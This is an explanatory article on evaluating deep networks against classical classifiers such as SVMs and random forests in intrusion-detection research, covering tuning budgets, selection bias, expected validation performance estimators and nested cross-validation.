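# Fair comparison of deep neural networks and classical classifiers in security research

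## What is compared, and where a comparison can become unfair

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In computer security, the inputs may be files, web pages, source code or network flows (summaries of individual connections, including duration, ports and packet counts). The classes are usually "benign" and one or more kinds of attack. Researchers build a classifier by collecting labelled examples and running a learning algorithm on them. Classical classifiers include the support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, the random forest and boosted trees. Deep networks are neural networks with several layers, which learn by gradient descent. Researchers who propose a deep network usually test it against a few classical classifiers, called baselines, and often report that the network performs better.

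A typical paper claims that its LSTM reaches an F1 of 0.98 and an SVM 0.95. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a deep network for sequences; F1 is a detection score between 0 and 1, defined below.) For example, *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (Hossan, Rubel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 98% precision and recall for an LSTM on a public set of simulated network traffic, and an F1 of about 96.4% for an SVM. Sometimes the classical method scores higher, as in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which reports an F1 of 99.98% for a random forest and 99.39% for an LSTM. To judge whether either result reflects the methods themselves, a reader also needs to know how many settings the researchers tried on each side, which data they scored those settings on, how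 many times they repeated the training, and whether both sides had the same examples to learn from.

### How the classifiers learn, and what there is to tune

Training sets a model's parameters. Hyperparameters are settings that someone has to choose before training starts. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes parameters as an output of the learner and hyperparameters as an input.

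An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Given examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b)).

The first term favors a wide margin, the second penalizes examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A flat boundary in the space that φ maps to can be curved in the original space. In practice, a kernel function applies this map implicitly. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ controls how far each example's influence reaches.

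A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the training rows and with a random subset of the features available at each split, and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. A deep network stacks layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. Gradient descent trains it by measuring the error on a small batch of examples and adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the error. One pass over the training set is an epoch. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters along the input, while LSTMs process it one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps.

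| Classifier | Main hyperparameters |
|---|---|
| SVM | C, kernel type, γ for an RBF kernel |
| Random forest | features on offer per split, rows per tree, minimum node size or maximum depth, number of trees |
| Boosted trees | learning rate, number of trees, depth, regularisation, row and column subsampling |
| Deep network | number, type and width of layers, learning rate and its schedule, batch size, optimiser, dropout rate, weight decay, number of epochs, and sequence length for an LSTM |

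Random forests need less tuning than neural networks. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2018) notes that a forest works reasonably well in most cases with its software package's default values, and that the number of trees only has to be high enough. Networks have no comparable all-purpose default. If a researcher tries every combination of five values per hyperparameter, an RBF SVM with two hyperparameters needs 25 trials, where a trial is one configuration trained and scored once. A network with eight needs 5⁸, or 390,625. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty because, as Bischl and colleagues point out, often only a few hyperparameters matter much for a given problem, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

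### Data roles, seeds and search

Researchers split their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training data and use the validation data, which are kept out of the fitting, to choose configurations, stopping points and alarm thresholds. They use the test data only once, after every choice is final. Hossan and colleagues, for instance, used validation data for early stopping. They allowed their networks up to 50 epochs but ended training after five without improvement in validation loss.

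When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes better use of them than a single train-test split. It divides the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part held out for testing each time, and averages the k scores. The average varies less than the score from a single split, but the k scores are not independent because the training sets overlap.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022), the seed in a neural network determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, which units dropout switches off, and the random validation sample for early stopping. In forests and boosted trees, it determines only which rows and columns each tree gets. The paper calls this the "model seed" and separates it from the "data seed", which determines the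 split into training, validation and test data.

Three hyperparameter search methods are common. Grid search tries every combination of preset values. Random search draws each value at random from a range. With nine trials and two hyperparameters, a grid tests only three values of each, while random search tests nine, which helps a lot if only one of the two matters. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. All three methods return the configuration with the best validation score, or close to it, and that score tends to overestimate future performance. The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each training part.

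### What the scores measure

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm above some decision threshold. Arp, Quiring and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, use the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of benign inputs, where benign inputs outnumber attacks 100 to 1. With 100 attacks the counts, known as a confusion matrix, are:

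| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, 99/100 = 0.99. The false-positive rate is 100/10,000 = 0.01. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 99/199, or about 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 99/(2 × 99 + 100 + 1), or about 0.66. Accuracy is 0.99, even though about half the alarms are false.

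If we raise the threshold so that the same detector catches 80 attacks with 10 false alarms, precision rises to 0.89, recall falls to 0.80 and F1 rises to 0.84. The model has not changed, so a gap of 0.03 in F1 can come from the choice of threshold alone.

Two other measures deal with this in different ways. AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, uses no single threshold. It equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so guessing gets 0.5. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate compares both detectors at the same rate of false alarms. At 0.1%, the detector above scores 0.80. The area under the precision-recall curve needs more care because the score for random guessing depends on the share of attacks in the data. In *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)*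 (2026), 83% of the data are attacks, so random guessing gets about 0.833.

A single poor result for a baseline is hard to interpret. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025), a study of aircraft position messages, reports a false-positive rate of 0.511 for an SVM and treats this as evidence in favour of deep models. That rate could be due to the SVM itself or to the choice of kernel, regularisation parameter C or decision threshold.

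### Three questions in one sentence

"The LSTM beats the SVM" can mean at least three things.

The claim that a neural network beats a classical classifier can mean that one trained model beats another, or that one training procedure beats another, so that anyone who ran both on fresh data of the same kind would usually get the same ranking. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells ships one finished classifier, so it needs the best one available. The maker of a mail program that learns to recognize each user's junk mail ships a learning algorithm, so it needs one that does well on data nobody has collected yet.

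Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the risk of a trained model from the risk of the algorithm that produced it. The risk of a trained model f is its expected loss on a new example, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]. The risk of an algorithm A at training size n is the average of R(f) over all the training sets of size n, and all the seeds, that could have produced f. A held-out test set easily estimates the model's risk, but the algorithm's risk is harder to test. They prove that a test that assumes nothing about the data, and can only run the algorithm and look at the results, has little power unless the available data are many times larger than n. The same holds for comparing two algorithms. A benchmark with the usual 80/20 split has only 1.25 times n examples. So a security paper that concludes "LSTMs work better here" from one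 such split is making a claim about algorithms after measuring only the trained models, and even careful repetition can support that claim only with added assumptions.

The third meaning is that one family beats another at a given search budget. Someone has to pick a configuration before a model such as an LSTM can be trained, so *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) counts the search as part of the procedure under test. Its pipeline, P(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S)), runs a search HOpt(S) on a dataset S with limited resources to get a configuration, then trains with it. Which family wins can depend on the size of the budget and on the unit it is measured in. Hossan and colleagues trained their SVM on a 30% subsample because SVMs are slow on large data, and they concede that this may have put it at a disadvantage. The comparison is unfair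 if the question is which procedure learns more from the same data, but the subsample might be legitimate if the question is which family does better within a fixed amount of computing time, provided the networks were held to the same limit.

### The observed gap as a sum of four parts

Write μ_N(B) for the expected score on new data of the network family after a search with budget B, and μ_C(B) for the classical one. Let B_N and B_C be the budgets the researchers really spent, b_N and b_C the selection bias in each reported score (the amount by which it overstates performance because it also served to choose the model), and e_N and e_C what is left over, random errors that average zero. Then the reported network score minus the reported classical score equals

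1. the real difference at an equal budget, μ_N(B) − μ_C(B),
2. plus the difference in search effort, [μ_N(B_N) − μ_N(B)] − [μ_C(B_C) − μ_C(B)],
3. plus the difference in selection bias, b_N − b_C,
4. plus random variation, e_N − e_C.

The same measured gap of 0.03 can come from very different real differences between the models. With invented numbers, the network could really be 0.005 better, with another 0.012 from its extra search, 0.008 from selection bias and 0.005 from luck. Or it could really be 0.045 better, with 0.020 lost to poor tuning and 0.005 gained by luck.

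The real difference can favour either method, and it may come from the inputs rather than the classifiers. Debnath and Das (2026), in *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity*, report 98.7% accuracy for their network and 91.2% for an SVM whose C and γ they chose by grid search. But the network's input was ten consecutive flows and the SVM's was one. The extra accuracy may be real and still come from the nine additional flows, which a researcher could also have given to an SVM as extra features. Hossan and colleagues explain their networks' lead over tree methods partly by the way attacks unfold across consecutive flows, yet by their own description the LSTM's ten steps were ten groups of features from a single flow, so it had no earlier flows to learn from.

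Search effort favours the network when its designers spend weeks tuning it but run the SVM once with default settings. It favours the SVM when both get 25 trials, which cover the SVM's grid but only a small part of the network's. The number of epochs is also a hyperparameter, so unequal training length can bias a comparison in the same way. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion* compares a newer recurrent network with an LSTM trained for five epochs on 20% of the training data, and attributes any difference purely to architecture because both had identical input. That inference also requires equal training. Comparing an LSTM trained this little with a well-grown forest would favour the forest.

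Selection bias favors whichever model was evaluated more often on the data used for the reported score. Often this is the network, especially if someone also picks the best epoch by its test score. But boosted trees, and SVMs on small datasets, take little compute to train, and a researcher who scores 500 boosted-tree configurations and only one network on the test set will inflate the trees' result. Arp and colleagues warn that calibrating thresholds on test data also easily produces over-optimistic results. Some leaks have little effect. Hossan and colleagues ranked their features with a random forest on the full dataset, including the test rows. With about 80 features and several hundred thousand flows, the inflation is probably tiny, and any benefit may have gone to the random forest.

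Random variation can favour either kind of model. Dietterich names four sources: which examples land in the test set, which land in the training set, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026), an LSTM averaged a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.776 over three seeds and a random forest 0.769, a lead smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. A single run could easily have put the forest ahead. A larger test set reduces only the first source of variation. Hossan and colleagues had up to about 160,000 test flows, and if those were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 96.5% would be √(0.965 × 0.035/160,000), about 0.05 percentage points. Their LSTM reached 98.4% accuracy and their SVM 96.5%, a gap far too big for the choice of test examples to explain. But the formula doesn't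 account for variation between seeds or training sets, and flows from the same attack are rarely independent.

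## The mathematics of search budgets and selected scores

Search effort and selection bias both come from training several configurations and keeping the one with the best score. The best score tends to rise with the number of configurations tried, even if all of them are equally good, just as the highest of fifty dice rolls tends to be higher than a single roll. A short calculation shows how large this rise is and how much of it would remain on new data.

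### Why the best of n trials rises with n

Suppose a researcher draws n configurations at random and scores each one on the validation set. Let F(x) be the probability that a single trial scores x or less. The best of the n scores x or less only if all of them do, which for independent trials has probability F(x)ⁿ. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected best is therefore

E[best of n] = 1 − ∫ F(x)ⁿ dx, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

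Since F(x) is at most 1, F(x)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, and the expected best score rises. One more trial adds ∫ F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x)) dx, which is never negative but gets smaller each time. Later trials add less because they are less likely to beat all the earlier ones. For example, the fiftieth trial has only a one in fifty chance of being the best so far.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n scores is μ + σcₙ, where cₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) derives this formula and gives c₅ ≈ 1.163 and c₁₀ ≈ 1.539. For 50 trials, c₅₀ is about 2.249.

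Suppose a network and an SVM have validation scores with the same distribution, normal with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.01. Neither family is better. A research team runs the SVM once, with default settings, and gets 0.900 on average. (This treats the default as a random draw, which is a little unfair to the SVM, since package developers pick defaults that tend to work.) The team then tries 50 configurations of its network, and the best one scores 0.90 + 0.01 × 2.249, or about 0.9225, on average. The team reports a lead of 0.0225 for the network. If it had tried 50 configurations of the SVM and run the network once, it would have reported the same lead for the SVM.

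Five trials give 52% of the gain from fifty, so tuning the baseline for even five trials removes about half of this source of unfairness.

### How much of the gain is real

A configuration can have a high validation score because it is good or because of luck on the validation data. Its validation score is V = T + ε, where T is its true performance on new data and ε is noise. Suppose T varies between configurations with standard deviation τ = 0.008, and ε has standard deviation ν = 0.006. If T and ε are independent, their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.008² + 0.006²) = 0.01, as before.

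For normal variables, the expected true performance of a configuration with validation score v is

E[T | V = v] = μ + (v − μ) · τ²/(τ² + ν²).

The fraction here is 0.000064/0.0001 = 0.64. A configuration that scores 0.01 above average on the validation data is on average only 0.0064 better than average on new data. The best of 50 scores 0.0225 above average, of which 0.64 × 0.0225 = 0.0144 is real and the other 0.0081 is selection bias. In general:

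- real gain = cₙ · τ²/√(τ² + ν²)
- selection bias = cₙ · ν²/√(τ² + ν²)

| Trials | cₙ | Expected best validation score | Real gain | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.9116 | 0.0074 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 0.9187 | 0.0120 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 0.9225 | 0.0144 | 0.0081 |
| 200 | 2.746 | 0.9275 | 0.0176 | 0.0099 |

If the team scores its chosen network on a fresh test set, it should expect 0.9144. That score is unbiased, and the chosen network is better than the untuned SVM. But the two model families are equally good, and the network leads by 0.0144 only because the team searched more network configurations. A fresh test set removes selection bias, but only tuning the SVM corrects for the unequal search.

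Whether an untuned baseline or an over-used validation set is the bigger problem depends largely on the size of the validation set. Near an accuracy of 0.90, a noise of 0.006 corresponds to 2,500 independent validation examples, because √(0.9 × 0.1/2,500) = 0.006. With 160,000 examples, the noise falls to 0.00075. The best of 50 configurations then gains about 0.018, almost all of it real, and the selection bias is below 0.0002. Many intrusion-detection datasets are this large, so in those studies the untuned baseline is probably a much bigger problem. However, flows from the same attack are rarely independent, so the effective number of examples can be far smaller.

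Bajgar and colleagues write the same formula for the chosen model's expected test score as μ_test + ρσ_test cₙ, where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. In the example, ρ is 0.8 and σ_test is 0.008, which again gives a gain of 0.0144. Their version is useful because a researcher can estimate ρ directly from finished runs. For the AS Reader, a reading-comprehension network, they found a rank correlation of 0.83 when the hyperparameters varied. When the hyperparameters were fixed and only the seed changed, they found correlations of 0.10 and 0.18 for the two networks they tested. Choosing among many hyperparameter settings by validation score can therefore bring a real gain in test score, whereas the best validation score among many seeds is mostly luck.

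The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of which fail in practice. Trials must be independent, which holds for random search but not for Bayesian search or for a person adjusting one setting at a time. The noise must be about equally large for every configuration and unrelated to its quality. ν should include only noise that differs between configurations. Configurations are usually scored on the same validation examples, and unusually easy examples raise every score without affecting which one is selected, so 0.006 is on the high side for 2,500 examples.

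The normal distribution also overestimates the gains from long searches, because real scores often have a long tail of bad configurations and an upper limit. The AS Reader's expected test accuracy rose from 61.3% with one random configuration to 63.3% with the best of five, but only to 63.5% with the best of twenty. If the scores were normally distributed, the same gain from one to five would imply about 64.5% for the best of twenty.

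### Estimating the curve from finished trials

Nobody needs to assume a normal distribution if a search has already produced a set of scores. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers publish the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one they used, which they call expected validation performance. It takes no extra training. Sort the scores of B finished trials from lowest to highest, x₁ to x_B, and estimate the expected best of n as

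Vₙ = Σ xᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ].

The bracket is the probability that xᵢ would be the highest of n scores drawn from the B with replacement. Drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice, and then the n draws contain fewer than n different trials. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the estimate is therefore too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials:

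Uₙ = Σ xᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Suppose five trials of a network scored 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and five trials of an SVM scored 0.900, 0.905, 0.910, 0.912 and 0.913. For n = 2, the first estimator gives the network's scores weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, for a total of 0.906. The unbiased one uses weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gets 0.909. The full curves are:

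| Budget n | Network, Vₙ | SVM, Vₙ | Network, Uₙ | SVM, Uₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8940 | 0.9080 | 0.8940 | 0.9080 |
| 2 | 0.9060 | 0.9106 | 0.9090 | 0.9113 |
| 3 | 0.9113 | 0.9117 | 0.9150 | 0.9124 |
| 4 | 0.9141 | 0.9122 | 0.9180 | 0.9128 |
| 5 | 0.9157 | 0.9125 | 0.9200 | 0.9130 |

The SVM is better with a budget of one or two trials, and the network is better with four or five. Curves cross like this when one family has a lower average but a wider spread. At three trials, the two estimators give different winners. The downward bias is larger for the family with the wider spread, in this case the network.

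Tang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real models. They tuned a simple multilayer perceptron and an LSTM to classify news documents, fitted distributions to the resulting scores, and simulated many searches from them. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough effort. With 25 finished trials, the first estimator on average ranked the perceptron higher at budgets of 20 to 25, although the LSTM was better. They also found that 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the finished trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 out of 50.

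The five researchers who proposed the first estimator replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accept that their estimator is biased but still recommend it, pointing out that the unbiased one varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations, their estimator had the lower mean squared error. They then ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a linear text classifier, and repeatedly drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from them. The unbiased estimator picked the wrong model more often in these smaller searches.

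Neither estimator is right for every purpose, but the dispute is mostly about budgets close to the number of trials run. When the two are equal (n = B), the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, including any luck that contributed to it. A researcher who wants to estimate the best score expected from 10 trials can run 50, and then the choice of formula hardly matters.

The curves also cross in practice. Card and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a CNN on a five-class sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the CNN was ahead with larger budgets. After 50 trials, the best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the CNN. A CNN trial took 39 seconds on a GPU and a logistic regression trial 1.56 seconds on a CPU, so the CNN would need a much larger budget to overtake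 logistic regression if the budget were counted in seconds. Two papers could therefore both claim equal tuning and reach opposite conclusions, with logistic regression favoured at five trials per model and the CNN at fifty.

### Boo(n)

Expected validation performance is calculated from validation scores, so it includes their selection bias. In the example with two identical families, its curve would reach 0.9225 at 50 trials, but the chosen model would score 0.9144 on test data. Bajgar and colleagues propose expected best-out-of-n performance, or Boo(n), to avoid this bias. They train m models, with m at least n, rank them by validation score, and average their test scores using the weights from the Vₙ formula. The result estimates the test score of the model with the best validation score out of n trained models.

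Boo(n) is mainly meant to make papers comparable when one team trained five models and another a hundred. The reader can compare the scores each would have got with the same n. Bajgar and colleagues use n = 5 for the AS Reader because it takes about two hours to train, so another group could repeat the five runs overnight.

The method assumes independent runs, so it covers seeds and random search but not Bayesian search, and its proposers say it does not fully correct for hyperparameter tuning. It also requires a test score for each of the m models. This does no harm as long as nobody uses those scores to choose anything, but researchers trying to finish a paper may be tempted to do so.

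### Search that nobody counts

All of this depends on knowing n, and for networks even the people who did the search often don't know the true n. According to *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), a user study of how human skill affects network tuning, the designer usually sets the hyperparameters by hand, and deep-learning researchers make little use of automated methods. The result is widely assumed to depend heavily on the designer's background knowledge. A designer may spend three weeks adjusting a network and an afternoon on the baseline, then report one final network configuration and honestly describe it as "the settings we used".

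Card and colleagues estimated such hidden effort by running a random search on published models and counting the trials needed for the expected best score to match the published one. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, this took 55 trials and about 18 days on a GPU. The BiDAF paper reported no such search, so its designers probably relied on some mix of tuning and prior knowledge. On a second task, SciTail, a simple word-overlap baseline matched its published score after 2 trials, while the proposed network needed 20. Larger budgets improved every model well beyond its published score, and the ranking changed with the budget. These estimates are rough because they depend on the ranges that Card and colleagues chose to search. Still, the gap between 2 and 20 trials suggests that the baseline got less attention than the new model.

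Published papers rarely describe their hyperparameter search in enough detail for a reader to check it. In a random sample of 50 experimental papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Card and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

Prior knowledge can help either side. People have used SVMs for decades and know roughly where good values of C and γ lie, so 25 SVM trials on a standard grid may draw on thousands of earlier ones. A new network has no such history. In the formula, this knowledge raises μ rather than n, so counting trials will not reveal it. Card and colleagues doubt that any simple method can make such a comparison fair. I think they are right in the strictest sense of "fair", but equal and reported budgets are still much better than unequal and unreported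 ones.

Choices made before training also count toward the search budget. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats preprocessing decisions as hyperparameters. If a team tries four ways of scaling or encoding its features and keeps the one that works best for the network, it has run four trials.

### Choosing on the test set

Test scores become biased in the same way as validation scores once someone uses them to choose a model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that calling data a "test set" does not make the estimates on it unbiased. In its example, a researcher tunes a network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on validation data, compares them on the test set, and picks the network for its higher score. This choice biases the network's test score. If the two models are equally good and each test score carries independent noise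 of 0.006, the winner's score is too high by 0.564 × 0.006 on average, or about 0.003.

That bias affects the winner's score. The difference between the two scores is still a fair estimate if the researcher would have published both whichever classifier won, but not if the researcher kept revising the network until its test score passed the SVM's and only then wrote the paper.

Three kinds of choice commonly leak into the test set:

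- **The configuration.** If the team in our example scores all 50 configurations on a test set of 2,500 examples and reports the best, it reports 0.9225 for a network that delivers 0.9144.
- **The best epoch.** A team trains for 100 epochs, scores the network on the test set after each one, and reports the highest score. Each epoch is a trial, though neighbouring epochs produce similar networks, so 100 epochs are worth far fewer than 100 independent trials. If the score wobbles with a standard deviation of 0.003 late in training, and the epochs amount to ten independent draws, the bonus is 1.539 × 0.003, or about 0.005. A standard SVM has no epochs to choose from and gets no bonus. Boosted trees do, if someone picks the number of trees the same way.
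- **The decision threshold.** Moving the threshold can change F1 a lot, as the detector in the previous section showed. Much of that gain is real and would also appear with a threshold chosen on validation data. The rest comes from fitting the threshold to the particular attacks in the test set, and it matters most when there are few of them. With 100 attacks and a recall of 0.80, recall alone has a standard error of 0.04.

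Making the same choices on validation data inflates the validation score by the same mechanism. This does less harm because the test set isn't used for selection, so the test score is still an unbiased estimate for the chosen model. Noise may still have led the team to choose a slightly worse configuration than it could have had. But if the team reports the winning validation score as its result, that score is inflated just as a test score would be if the team had used the test set for selection.

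### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Researchers with too little data for a separate test set may cross-validate every configuration and report the best average, which is a selected score like any other. Wainer and Cawley (2018) call this flat cross-validation in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*.

Nested cross-validation keeps the choosing and the scoring apart. With 25 SVM configurations and five parts at both levels, it works like this:

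1. Split the data into five outer parts and set the first aside.
2. Split the remaining data into five inner parts. Train each of the 25 configurations five times, leaving out a different inner part each time, and average its five scores.
3. Take the configuration with the best average and train it on everything except the outer part set aside in step 1.
4. Score this model once on that outer part.
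5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer parts, with a completely new search each time.
6. Average the five outer scores and report the result.

This takes 5 × (25 × 5 + 1) = 630 training runs, compared with 125 for the flat version. If a network needs an hour per run, the 630 runs take about 26 days.

The five searches may pick different configurations, which is fine because the average describes the whole procedure of searching and then training, rather than any single configuration. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data. Any step that uses the labels, including feature selection, early stopping and the choice of threshold, has to happen inside the outer loop. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces this approach back to the statistician Stone, who separated using cross-validation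 to choose a model from using it to assess one.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect of omitting the outer loop. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples each, 20 per class, with 6,000 features that were pure noise, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned an SVM over a wide grid of C and γ, and a simpler method called shrunken centroids over its one parameter, and recorded the lowest cross-validated error. They then measured the true error of each tuned classifier on 20,000 fresh samples.

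| Classifier, on noise data | Mean lowest cross-validated error | Mean true error | Datasets with a bias above 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| SVM | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

The average bias was 12 points for one method and 8 for the other, and on more than a fifth of the datasets a worthless classifier appeared to beat chance by over 20 points. Varma and Simon explain why. If K configurations have the same true error, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the lowest estimate falls below it with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 99.9% for ten configurations.

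Nested cross-validation removed nearly all of this optimism but slightly overestimated the error. It gave 54.2% for shrunken centroids on the noise data. For an SVM on data with ten informative features, it gave 35.3% where the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute this to the smaller training sets, which had 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain part of the SVM's overestimate, but it cannot explain the one on the noise data, where an extra training sample carries no useful information. A more likely cause is that leaving one sample out of a balanced set makes that sample's class the minority in training, which biases the classifier against that class.

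Forty samples with 6,000 features is an extreme case from genetics. Few security datasets look like that, although a study of a rare malware family might. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* repeated the noise experiment at different sample sizes. Nested cross-validation and a plain train/test split stayed at chance level at every size. Only methods that pooled training and test data scored above chance.

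Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 more ordinary benchmarks, with 140 to 1,300 training examples and up to 100 random splits of each. Their classifier was kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the SVM with two hyperparameters. In one experiment they tuned it once on all the data and then ran cross-validation with the settings fixed, as some researchers do after a "preliminary study". The error looked lower than with tuning afresh inside each fold on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest bias was on a breast cancer dataset, where three classifiers, all properly tuned, were only 0.22 points apart.

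A second experiment, by Cawley and Talbot, showed that a change in tuning protocol alone can make one classifier appear better than others. When tuning was repeated on every split, the three kernel classifiers they compared had nearly equal average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then switched only kernel ridge regression to a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five splits and uses the median settings for all of them. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, a statistically significant lead. A similar false lead can appear when a security paper compares a new model tested under one protocol with baseline scores obtained under another.

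Using the shortcut for all three methods did not fully restore the tie. Kernel ridge regression still ranked first, but its lead was no longer significant. In a direct comparison with one of the other two methods, it benefited significantly more from the shortcut on 5 of the 13 benchmarks. Applying the same biased evaluation to every method therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the bias can be larger for one method than for another.

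### When nesting is unnecessary

Wainer later worked with Cawley, a co-author of the earlier paper, to test whether nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation. They ran 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets, splitting each dataset in half six times. They used one half to choose an algorithm by flat and by nested cross-validation, and the other to measure how well each choice performed. The two procedures picked the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among the three strongest (random forest, RBF SVM and gradient boosting) and 62% of the time when choosing among all 12. When the procedures disagreed, the difference in performance between their choices was usually smaller than the ordinary error in estimating accuracy.

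A company that wants a good malware detector can usually skip the outer loop of nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley say that this does not extend to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another. Their own rankings changed with the procedure. Nested cross-validation put the random forest first, with an average rank of 3.4, ahead of the SVM at 3.6 and gradient boosting at 4.0. Flat cross-validation put gradient boosting first at 3.0 and the random forest third at 4.0. Gradient boosting had three hyperparameters and the other two had two each, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra one gave it more room to fit the validation folds.

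None of their algorithms had more than three hyperparameters, and they say they are less confident about comparisons that involve deep networks. Their result therefore doesn't cover a paper claiming that a network beats an SVM, because that is a scientific claim about methods and one of the methods has many more hyperparameters. Such a paper still needs the outer loop or an untouched test set.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that in most cases of interest no estimator of the best configuration's true performance is unbiased in general, so the direction of the remaining bias matters. A reader can be much more confident in a win over a baseline when the estimate tends to be too low than when it tends to be too high, because upward bias could explain the win. Nested cross-validation usually errs on the low side, which makes it a good choice for evaluating the method a paper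 promotes.

### Overtuning

Besides inflating a score, a long search can leave the researcher with a worse model than a shorter search would have. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They compare the true errors of successive leaders, where the leader after each trial is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement in true error that any leader achieved over the first configuration.

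Suppose the successive leaders have true errors of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08. The search has overtuned by 0.01, and the relative value is 0.01/0.03, or one third. If the last error were 0.11, the relative value would be 1.33, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration. Overtuning differs from selection bias. If every configuration looks two points better than it is, the bias is two points, but the ranking is correct and tuning has done no harm.

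In the simple model with normal scores, a longer search never lowers the expected true score of the selected configuration, because a higher validation score always means a higher expected true score. This no longer holds when some configurations have noisier scores than others, or when the search starts to fit quirks of the validation data. Cawley and Talbot showed this on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples. As they tuned a classifier with a separate scale for each feature, the average cross-validated error kept falling, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

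They found a similar effect on their 13 real benchmarks. A kernel with a single shared scale had significantly lower test error on most of them than a kernel with one scale per feature, even though the more flexible kernel can do everything the simpler one can and its best possible performance is therefore at least as good. On a heart disease dataset, the simpler kernel had a test error of 16.7% and the flexible one 22.8%, although the flexible one had the better cross-validation score. The flexible kernel was significantly better on only one benchmark. Extra hyperparameters can thus hurt a method even with diligent tuning. This is a real disadvantage on small data, and a test score that includes it is not unfair to the network.

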